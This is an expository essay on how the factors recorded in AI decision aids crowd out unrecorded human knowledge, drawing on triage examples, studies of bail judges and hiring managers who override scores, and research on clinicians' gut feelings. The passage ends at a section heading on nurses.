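# How Recorded Factors Crowd Out Unrecorded Ones in Decisions Made with AI

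## Recorded and unrecorded factors in a decision made with AI

A decision aid is an AI system or scoring formula that informs a person's decision. Hospitals use decision aids to rank patients by risk, and child-protection agencies use them to screen hotline calls. Each aid works from data, and the person who reads its output usually knows a few things that the data leave out. Researchers disagree about how people use that extra knowledge once they see a score, and about how much of it deserves any weight.

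Suppose a hospital tool gives each patient in a group a 10% risk of serious deterioration. One in ten looks gravely ill to the nurse (grey, sweating, slow to answer), and patients who look like that have a true risk of 55%. The rest have a true risk of 5%. The average risk is 10% (0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5), so the tool is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 10% of the patients it scores at 10% deteriorate. An audit that compares scores with outcomes will find nothing wrong, even though no patient in the group has a 10% risk. The score is less than a fifth of the true risk for patients who look ill and double the true risk for the others.

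("True" needs a little care. The 55% is itself an average over everyone who looks gravely ill, and a blood test might split them again into a 90% group and a 20% group. It is the risk given the tool's data plus what the nurse can see.)

Recorded factors are considerations in the data that the aid uses, such as the patient's age and pulse. The patient's grey face is an unrecorded factor because it is relevant to the decision but missing from those data. It is also private information, since the nurse knows it and it helps predict the outcome. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* makes the same distinction between data that the algorithm uses and data that only the human can use.

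### Four ways for a factor to be missing

The simplest case is a factor that nobody wrote down. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes call workers at a child-maltreatment hotline. The hotline's risk model uses administrative records about the family. The worker has those records too, but has also just listened to the caller.

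Other factors are in a database that the aid doesn't use. Holstein and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a comatose patient will recover after cardiac arrest from brain-wave (EEG) signals alone. The physician may have a series of other test results on file. These results count as unrecorded here because they are missing from the aid's data, though an engineer could add them without asking the physician anything.

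Adding the nurse's impression would be harder. The hospital could give her a box to tick, "looks gravely ill", but she may be responding to the patient's colour, posture and speech in a way she can't fully put into words, and the tick would record only part of this. Holstein and colleagues suggest that this difficulty is one reason such information stays out of the data.

Some factors concern values rather than prediction. Suppose the patient with the 55% risk has told the nurse that she never wants to go into intensive care again. Her wish matters a great deal to what the hospital should do, but it doesn't change her risk, so even a tool that perfectly predicted how her heart and lungs would function would not capture it. Holstein and colleagues' term "unobservables" wouldn't cover her wish either, because it refers to features that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model.

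People who work with a decision aid often can't tell which factors are missing. In research that Holstein and colleagues review, hotline workers told interviewers they were unsure what information the model had. This uncertainty itself causes errors. A nurse who wrongly assumes that the tool has already accounted for a patient's grey face will reasonably make no adjustment for it.

### How much weight is too little

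Crowding out means that a factor gets less weight than its relevance warrants because other factors are recorded, counted or displayed. An experiment can't establish crowding out just by showing that people give their own opinion less weight once they see a score, because good advice should have that effect. Suppose the nurse reads the chart, looks at the patient and puts the risk at 80%. Then she sees the tool's estimate of 10%, which reminds her how rarely patients with such a chart deteriorate, and she lowers her own to 55%. Her original opinion has lost weight, and her new estimate is right. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that when people respond too little to AI predictions, the cause is more often overconfidence in their own information than distrust of the AI. Such people would do better if they relied a little less on themselves.

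The fault must therefore be narrower than that, namely giving private information too little weight for what it adds to the recorded data. In the triage example, of 1,000 patients with a score of 10%, 100 will deteriorate, and 55 of those look gravely ill. Of the 900 who won't deteriorate, 45 look gravely ill. The look is eleven times as common among patients who will deteriorate (55% against 5%), so seeing it should multiply the odds by eleven, from 1:9 to 11:9, which is a risk of 55%. A nurse who sees the look and raises the tool's figure only to 20% has multiplied the odds by 2.25. If she raised it so little because of the number on the screen, that is crowding out. A nurse who raises it to 80% has given the look too much weight. If sick-looking patients with that score deteriorated no more often than the rest, the look should get no weight, however strongly the nurse felt about it.

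Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give the general form of this benchmark. Write R(D) for the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows only the decisions or predictions D and makes the best possible use of them. The value that a further signal V adds is then

R(D ∪ V) − R(D).

How much the nurse's impression adds to the tool's score depends on what it is used for. If the goal is accuracy, measured by squared error, the impression reduces the expected error by a quarter, from 0.09 to 0.0675. If the goal is to make a decision, its value depends on the cut-off. Suppose the hospital gives a monitored bed to anyone whose risk is above 20%. The impression then changes what happens to one patient in ten. With a cut-off of 60%, it changes nothing, so it has no value for that decision, even though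 it is just as accurate.

Guo and colleagues measure decisions against the best possible use of what was known at the time, and object to the common practice of scoring people on outcomes. By the triage numbers, 45 of every 100 patients who look gravely ill will be fine. A nurse who gave those 45 patients monitored beds was not wrong to do so, given the information available.

The value of an observation can depend heavily on the records it is combined with. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI, working from independent evidence, each catch 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm alone leaves the chance of disease at 6.5%, probably too low to treat, so the doctor's bedside observations and the AI each look nearly useless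 when judged alone. When both raise an alarm, the chance of disease is 83.1%.

People who value their own knowledge can still fall short of the benchmark if they average their estimate with the tool's. If the tool's estimate is 10% and the nurse's is 55%, she might settle on 32.5%. Her 55% already took account of everything in the tool's figure, so she had no reason to average the two, even though doing so feels fair. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that a weighted average of forecasts gives shared information the right weight but private information too little, because the weight on each forecast applies to both. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people tend to use a fixed weighted average whether or not they know something the algorithm lacks. They follow the algorithm too closely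 when their private information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't.

Double counting can also crowd out unrecorded factors. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's advice as independent of her own evidence when the two overlap. Suppose the nurse relies on four equally good cues, three of them on the chart, and the tool relies on six, including those three. There are seven distinct cues, so each deserves a seventh of the weight (leaving aside the starting estimate). If she pools the two opinions as if they were independent, she counts ten cues. The three shared cues get a fifth of the weight each, and the cue only she noticed gets a tenth, even though she never decided to discount it.

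This benchmark has two limits. First, to test how useful the nurse's impressions are, somebody has to record them and compare them with outcomes. They are then no longer unrecorded, so most of the clean evidence will come from experiments. Second, the benchmark can't account for values until somebody decides what counts as a good result. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the patient's wish to stay out of intensive care is part of the payoff, and no amount of extra information about her risk will reveal it.

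### Automation bias, over-reliance and model error

Crowding out is easy to confuse with automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The two overlap when a nurse notices the grey face, thinks "that can't be right", and signs off on the 10% anyway. But automation bias can also involve recorded facts, as when a tool misreads a lab value plainly visible on the chart and the doctor goes along with it. And crowding out doesn't require a contradiction. The patient's wish about intensive care can fail to come up even though it doesn't conflict with any risk score.

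Researchers who study human–AI teams more often use the term over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice (under-reliance is rejecting correct advice). These terms suit a tool that names a diagnosis, but they fit the triage tool poorly. Its 10% is the right answer for someone who has only the chart, so it isn't clearly incorrect advice.

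For the same reason, the example contains no model error. The best model anyone could fit to the recorded data would still give 10%. It would be a model error if the tool gave 10% when those data supported 20%, and a better model would fix that.

### Older ideas about what records leave out

Political scientists, pollsters and others have described parts of this problem in settings without AI. James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale, wrote about legibility, the degree to which something is simple and standard enough for an outsider to read and act on. He had objections to legibility but also saw its uses. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, he describes a road between two Connecticut towns, Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which is all they need to know locally. But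 several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher sending help to a car crash on this one needs a map that labels it Route 77.

Scott's main example of the harm is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know what revenue a forest would yield, so they sorted trees into five size classes and calculated the timber. Their figures left out the leaves that villagers used for fodder and thatch, the bark they used for medicine, and nearly every plant and animal that wasn't for sale. Foresters then replanted the woods to suit the calculation, with trees of one species and age in straight rows. For nearly a century the yields were steady and the costs low. Then the soil that the old forest had built up was depleted, and growth declined steeply. The calculation had omitted both values and a predictive factor. The villagers' uses were a matter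 of values, and the officials could have learned about them by asking. The ecology of the soil was a predictive factor that would have mattered even to someone who cared only about timber.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the local, practical knowledge that such schemes overlook, which people gain by doing things like sailing a boat or shearing sheep and can't get from written instructions. He argues that formal systems always depend on informal practices that they don't recognise and can't create, but says he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against planning.

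In a 1971 speech to marketing executives, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described four steps by which people come to ignore what they can't easily measure. First they measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine up to a point. Next they disregard everything else, or give it an arbitrary number. Then they presume that it isn't very important, and finally they conclude that it doesn't exist. He called this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War. In 1962 an Air Force general, Edward Lansdale, reportedly told McNamara that his list of measures for the war lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then rubbed it out because he couldn't measure it. The story is persuasive because people now agree that the x-factor mattered. While a decision is still being made, people disagree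 about whether an unmeasured factor matters, and Yankelovich's steps offer no way to settle that.

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data are available rather than where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a lamppost because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) found a version of the effect in medical genetics, where diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where the early efforts had failed. The effect limits what information people gather, before they weigh any of it. A nurse who sees a reassuring 10% on her screen may not walk over to the bed, so she forms no impression of the patient to weigh against the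 number.

### Four positions

People who think about decision aids fall roughly into four camps. The first would decide by the recorded factors alone, because people who depart from a good formula add more error than knowledge. The second says that experts know things the records lack, and that a sound decision needs someone with the standing to act on that knowledge. The third sees prediction as only part of the problem, because using a score gradually changes what the decision is for, and people stop considering purposes that nobody scores. The fourth thinks the gap between recorded and unrecorded factors is mostly temporary, and would close it by recording more and using AI to analyze the notes, speech and images that older formulas could not use.

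## The case for letting recorded factors decide

The idea that a formula should usually overrule an expert goes back to *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients. Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. Either a clinician thinks the case over and forms a view, or a clerk puts the facts into a formula that always gives the same answer for the same facts. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl found, the formula predicted at least as well as the clinician.

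Later reviews covered many more studies and reached the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, covered 136 studies and found that formulas were almost always at least as accurate as human judges. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others formulas and judges were about equally accurate. Although the average advantage wasn't enormous, many of the formulas were very simple, and the human judges were trained.

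These comparisons show more about how people combine facts than about what they notice. The data Grove and Meehl have in mind can include an interviewer's ratings. If the nurse in the triage example wrote down how ill each patient looked, a formula could use her rating too, and might well use it better than she does.

Giving people more facts doesn't necessarily make them as accurate as an algorithm. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* re-examines an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict which of them would commit another crime within two years. The participants were 62% accurate, against 65% for COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use. But they found out after each answer whether they were right, which judges don't. When the follow-up withheld this feedback, the algorithms' lead over people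 grew. The algorithms were also more accurate than people when both had a longer list of risk factors.

### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should stick with the formula, because a broken leg is easy to recognise and rules out the trip, but is too rare for anyone to have put it in the equation. The grey face in the triage example is a weaker reason to override a formula, since 45% of the patients who look that ill will be fine.

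Meehl argued that if experts were good at spotting "broken legs" (unusual facts that make a formula's prediction wrong), they would be more accurate than formulas overall, and they aren't. Even an expert who never misses a broken leg can do worse than a formula if she sees too many that aren't there. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. Ten of its mistakes involve a real broken leg, and the expert corrects all ten. She also overrides the formula in 100 cases where she wrongly sees a broken leg and the formula is right as often as usual. This turns 80 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, so she finishes with 750 right answers, 50 fewer than the formula alone. With more than 16 such false alarms, her overrides would do more harm than good.

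Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, side with Meehl on the whole but point out that his argument wrongly treats all errors as equally bad. In the example above, the expert's overrides would be worth having if missing a broken leg did more than six times the harm of an ordinary mistake. A hospital could easily take that view of a patient who dies because nobody moved him to intensive care. So the argument works best where errors do about the same harm, and someone who wants to make an exception has to show that the rare errors are much worse.

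### Interviews that made predictions worse

Many organisations use unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like, to look for unusual but decisive facts that the records miss. Dana and colleagues report that in 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants late in the season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from interviews. By the end of their training and a further year of practice, they had done as well as the students the school had wanted, both academically and with patients.

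Those interviews apparently added nothing. To find out whether interviews can make predictions worse, Dana and colleagues asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict other students' grades for a semester. Each participant interviewed one student for 20 minutes. Most also made a prediction for a second student, whom they hadn't met. They had each student's previous grade average, which the experimenters told them was the best statistical predictor. The participants' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.61 when they hadn't met the student and at 0.31 when they had. If they had just copied down the previous average, the correlation would have been 0.65.

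In some of the interviews, the interviewee stopped answering honestly halfway through and secretly chose yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. No interviewer noticed. These interviewers agreed slightly more than those who had heard honest answers that the interview had given them valuable information (3.31 against 3.00 on a four-point scale), though the difference could easily be chance. In a separate survey of 169 students, 57% said they would rather have a random interview than none.

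Dana and colleagues offer two explanations. People can make a coherent story out of almost any answers, which explains the confidence. Irrelevant details also make people rely less on the good information they have, an effect psychologists call dilution. Dilution is crowding out in the opposite direction, because people give less weight to the dull number on file when they have a vivid, unrecorded impression. Even if scores do push out human impressions, those impressions may have been pushing out the facts beforehand.

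The experiment was small in one important respect, since all the interviewers predicted the same seven sets of grades, from five students. In a second experiment, which used recorded interviews and eight new students, predictions were about as accurate after watching an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26). But in a study by Edgar Kausel and collaborators, described in Scientific American, managers picked the better of two airline employees less often when they saw interview scores as well as the results of intelligence and personality tests.

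Unstructured interviews have some value as evidence. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) cite a meta-analysis in which unstructured interviews correlated with later job performance at 0.33, against 0.44 for structured ones. But the 0.33 doesn't show whether an employer who already has good test scores should add an unstructured interview. The students' 0.31 with the interview was close to that figure, yet they did better without it.

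### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions are a good way to test this on professionals. US judges decide whether to release or jail people awaiting trial, and courts record whether those they release miss a hearing or get arrested again. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City and simulated letting it decide. The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

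Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could see a score and depart from it, a situation that a simulation replacing judges doesn't cover. They examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have jailed.

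Some of these overrides only mean that a judge is stricter or more lenient than the people who set the cut-off. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed:

loss from overrides = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate).

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, her M is compared with the M of an algorithm that releases the 83% with the lowest scores. The difference is zero for a judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency. A positive difference means that more of the defendants she released missed court or were arrested again than if the algorithm had chosen the same number.

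The second term in that formula is hard to measure because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done. This serious objection applies to every study that compares a formula with past human decisions. Depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm can be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

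Angelova and colleagues got round the problem by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and those defendants' later conduct shows how risky the whole group is. The researchers plotted all 62 judges' release and misconduct rates and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone. As a check, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best- and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

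The main estimate is that 90% of the judges did worse. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people by lottery, although the margin of error is wide (roughly 41% to 97%). Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. The judges' selection therefore seems to have been slightly worse than no selection, although releasing everybody would have led to more incidents in total because more people would have been free.

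About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To study what set such judges apart, Angelova and colleagues used a somewhat wider group made up of every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did for defendants with similar records, and they had no more experience on the bench. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group.

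The researchers then built a model of each group's habits, using only the facts given to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The skilled judges did better than the model of their habits, so whatever else they were using was helping. The other judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by following their own usual practice and ignoring everything the algorithm wasn't given.

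The less skilled judges often relied on information that was a poor guide to risk. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address or a missing phone number, and too little to warnings from court staff that a defendant might be dangerous. They also reacted to irrelevant events. If police arrested a released defendant for a homicide or similar crime, and the case came before one of these judges, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The skilled judges' rate hardly moved. Of the 28 judges who answered a survey, the skilled ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

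Two features of this court limit how far the result applies elsewhere. By law, its judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so mercy or a defendant's family ties can't count as a good reason for an override. The judges also usually decide before the hearing, from a printed report, and the hearing is a video call of under five minutes in which the judge typically asks nothing. Most of the private information was therefore on the same sheet of paper as the score. The study is strong evidence about how judges use details printed alongside a score, but much weaker evidence about a nurse at the bedside or a judge who questions someone for half an hour.

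The 90% figure also doesn't carry over to other cities or tests. In a paper covered by Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about risk. His figure is lower partly because it is a minimum that includes only judges whose decisions can't be explained by unusual priorities or by information missing from the data.

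### Managers, inspectors and retailers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms' main problem was turnover. Half of new workers left within 99 days, and the firms had paid for several weeks of training. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could follow or ignore the rating. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

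The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. They reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more of them should end up with better workers. Instead, among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. In the firms that measured output per hour, these workers showed no sign of making up for their shorter stays by being more productive.

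Here too, outcomes are known only for people who got the job. Hoffman and colleagues partly filled the gap by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. The firms kept no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down appears to have ignored the test. The result held for groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The managers mostly didn't supervise the people they hired, and the work involved no teams. Personal judgment might be worth more in jobs where people have to get on with each other.

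City inspectors also overrode algorithms in a trial evaluated by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*. Their department tested two algorithms, one simpler than the other, and both predicted much better than the inspectors did. The department gained nothing because of the overrides, which didn't serve its other goals either.

Retail and supply-chain companies provide the best evidence that some overrides help. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied four companies whose planners adjust software forecasts of demand by hand. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, which suggests that they were too optimistic about sales. A planner who halves a forecast has probably heard something specific,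 such as that a customer is leaving, while one who adds 3% may have no particular reason.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a tool that recommended which products to stock. The overrides reduced profit overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. This fits the broken-leg argument fairly well. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, and a merchant may know why customers have started asking for it.

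### What an average loss leaves open

A manager whose exceptions turn out badly on average may still have made some very good ones. Suppose a nurse overrides the triage tool 100 times. In 20 cases she has noticed something important, and each of those overrides does two units of good. The other 80 each do one unit of harm. Her overrides do 40 units of net harm, so the hospital would gain by banning them. But it would gain twice as much by banning only the bad ones, and a study that reports only the average can't show that larger gain.

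Hoffman and colleagues are careful about this. They conclude that managers overrule the test partly because they are biased or mistaken, which leaves room for real knowledge as well. The skilled judges are direct evidence of such knowledge. (Statisticians can also test whether experts' decisions contain information that the recorded data lack, and experts can pass that test while doing worse than the formula overall.)

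The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. The random interviews suggest that the people making them usually can't, since interviewers found random answers as informative as honest ones. Their employers have trouble too, because a firm can't check whether a manager who hired someone with a poor score had private evidence or just liked him. Track records are more promising. Angelova and colleagues compared judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases and found a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so the differences between judges persist. But even with hundreds of cases per judge, most individual estimates were too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably, and a nurse who makes a dozen overrides a year has made too few to be judged by. Where nobody can tell which overrides are good,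 the decision should rest on how overrides perform on average, and in most of these studies the formula does better.

### Numbers as a check on insiders

The first camp also argues that people outside an institution can check a number but not a hunch. This argument would apply even if experts predicted as well as formulas.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the classic study of this subject, the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials often adopt strict numerical rules because outsiders distrust the officials, rather than because the rules give better answers. A profession with enough standing can rely on its own judgment without being challenged. Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours and faced opposition from railways, electricity companies and rival agencies. The Corps developed increasingly formal cost-benefit calculations largely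 to defend its choices against these opponents. The rules limited the favours its engineers could do for friends, but also shielded them from criticism.

Recorded factors are also easier for a person harmed by a decision to challenge. If a risk score counts four previous arrests and a defendant has had two, his lawyer can produce the record and ask for a correction. If the judge jailed him because something about him seemed off, there is no record to correct, and he may never learn the reason. Even a true and relevant unrecorded factor can be unfair to use against someone who has no chance to answer it.

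Discretion can also affect some groups more than others. In the mid-Atlantic court, after a serious crime by an unrelated defendant, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm began to recommend lenient bail, judges differed in how far they followed it, and the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew.

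Such a gap can appear even if no judge treats white and Black defendants differently. Suppose two judges each grant lenient bail to half of the defendants with a certain score, regardless of race. The first hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants with that score, and the second hears 20 white and 80 Black. A new tool then recommends leniency for all of them. The first judge raises her rate to 90% for both groups, while the second ignores the tool. White defendants now get lenient bail 82% of the time and Black defendants 58%, although both rates were 50% before the tool arrived.

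In a 2019 working paper on sentencing in Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that racial gaps grew in the courts that seemed to use risk scores most. This finding supports neither side clearly, since supporters of formulas can blame the judges' remaining discretion and critics can blame the scores. Discretion also doesn't always widen the gaps. Angelova and colleagues found that about a third of the judges they studied treated white and non-white defendants of the same risk more equally than the algorithm did, and these judges tended to be more accurate than the others.

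The accountability argument depends on people being able to see how the formula works. If a company keeps its scoring method secret, a defendant may find the score harder to challenge than the decision of a judge who has to explain herself in open court. The argument also counts less against unrecorded factors than the evidence on accuracy does, because it applies only to reasons that stay hidden. The nurse could address this concern by writing down "grey, sweating, slow to answer" before she overrides the score.

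## The case that experts know things the records lack

People who defend expert judgment can accept most of the evidence that formulas are more accurate on average. They claim that experts know relevant facts that no formula has as inputs, so a decision made without the expert is made without those facts. The idea is older than AI, and its best-known versions come from an economist and a chemist.

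### Hayek and Polanyi

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning. Planners work from statistics, but much useful knowledge is about what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be very important to a particular decision. Hayek concluded that society can use this knowledge only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively takes part in it.

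Hayek accepted that numbers can be useful. The shipper doesn't know what is happening in distant markets, but she can learn as much as she needs from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. A risk score also sums up things a nurse hasn't seen, in this case thousands of past patients. But unlike a price, which people move by buying and selling based on what they know on the spot, the score reflects only the data that somebody put into it.

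A shipper who knows that a ship is half empty can tell a planner, though the ship may sail before the planner acts. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others without knowing how. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student listening to specialists discuss chest X-rays. At first she sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches. After some weeks of looking and listening, she begins to see signs of disease, though nobody has given her a rule for finding them.

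Polanyi also noticed that police could get some of this knowledge from witnesses by having them choose from a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witnesses still couldn't explain how they knew which nose was right. So a person's judgments can sometimes be recorded without recording the tacit knowledge behind them.

### When intuition deserves trust

Neither Hayek nor Polanyi gives a way to tell real knowledge from a confident mistake. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree about this, tried to provide one in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions quickly without being able to say how.

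They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern she has learned. She can learn such patterns only if the environment is regular enough that the cues she observes reliably indicate what happens next, and if she has long practice with quick, clear feedback. Her confidence doesn't show whether these conditions hold, since people feel sure of themselves either way.

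Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau of how well experienced people perform in different occupations. Livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors do well. Stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and people who select staff do badly. Much of the evidence in favour of formulas comes from these last three groups, in the studies of bail judges, the Texas medical school and hiring managers. A bail judge never learns how the people she jailed would have behaved, and the managers whom Hoffman and colleagues studied mostly didn't supervise the people they hired. A ward nurse usually finds out within a day whether she was right to worry, so the poor record of judges and managers is weak evidence about nurses.

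Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor whose hunches about which patients would develop typhoid kept coming true. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between. Most studies of expert intuition have a milder form of this problem, since experts usually act on their beliefs and so affect the outcome.

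### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,890 children who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders for a new illness. Only 21 of them went into hospital with a serious infection. At the end of each visit, the doctor said whether the child seemed seriously ill, judging by the history, observation and examination. The doctor also said whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why.

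The useful cases are those where the two answers differed. Doctors judged 3,369 children not to be seriously ill, and six of these turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six and about 44 of the 3,363 others. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the feeling was among children with a serious infection, is

(2/6) ÷ (44/3,363) = 25.5.

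A gut feeling therefore raised the estimated risk from about 0.2% to about 4%. That is still low, but high enough to justify a second look, and Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination and advice from a more experienced clinician.

The figure of 25.5 depends on two children, and it would have been about 13 if the doctor had felt nothing about one of them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, though even 7.9 would make the feeling a useful sign. But the study compared gut feelings with the same doctors' explicit assessments, not with a formula. It shows that doctors can pick up on something they fail to include in their own reasoning, which is Polanyi's point. A good formula might have caught those two children as well.

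The doctors were responding partly to what parents told them. If a parent said that this illness was unlike the child's earlier ones, the odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high. The parent has seen every previous fever and so has knowledge of time and place in Hayek's sense, and a doctor could easily record what the parent knows. But the signs that the researchers recorded explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could be tacit knowledge or noise.

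More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings that went against their assessment, and those feelings were about as accurate as their juniors'. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors learn over time to include the same cues in their conscious assessment. Doctors also don't always act on the feeling. They didn't refer nine of the 21 children with serious infections to hospital at the first visit, although in four of those cases the doctor had felt that something was wrong. The doctors attributed one of the four cases to asthma and the others to viral infections. They weren't shown a score, so even without a computer, doctors may favor a plausible diagnosis over a feeling they can't explain.

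Gut feeling was a weaker sign in a hospital. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had the feeling for half of the children with serious infections and 16% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3.1 (confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1). Urbane and colleagues call this "not significantly predictive", which is too harsh given the difference between the two groups. But the feeling may not have added much to a checklist. In 21 of the 23 cases where it was right, the child also had at least one standard warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. Family doctors often see children earlier in an illness, before such signs appear, so they may have more use for intuition.

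The Riga doctors were better at sensing that a child was fine. They felt reassured about 38% of the children without a serious infection and only 4% of those with one. Parental concern, which mattered a lot in Flanders, was nearly useless in Riga, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Perhaps this is because most parents who take a child to an emergency department are worried.

### Nurses who worry

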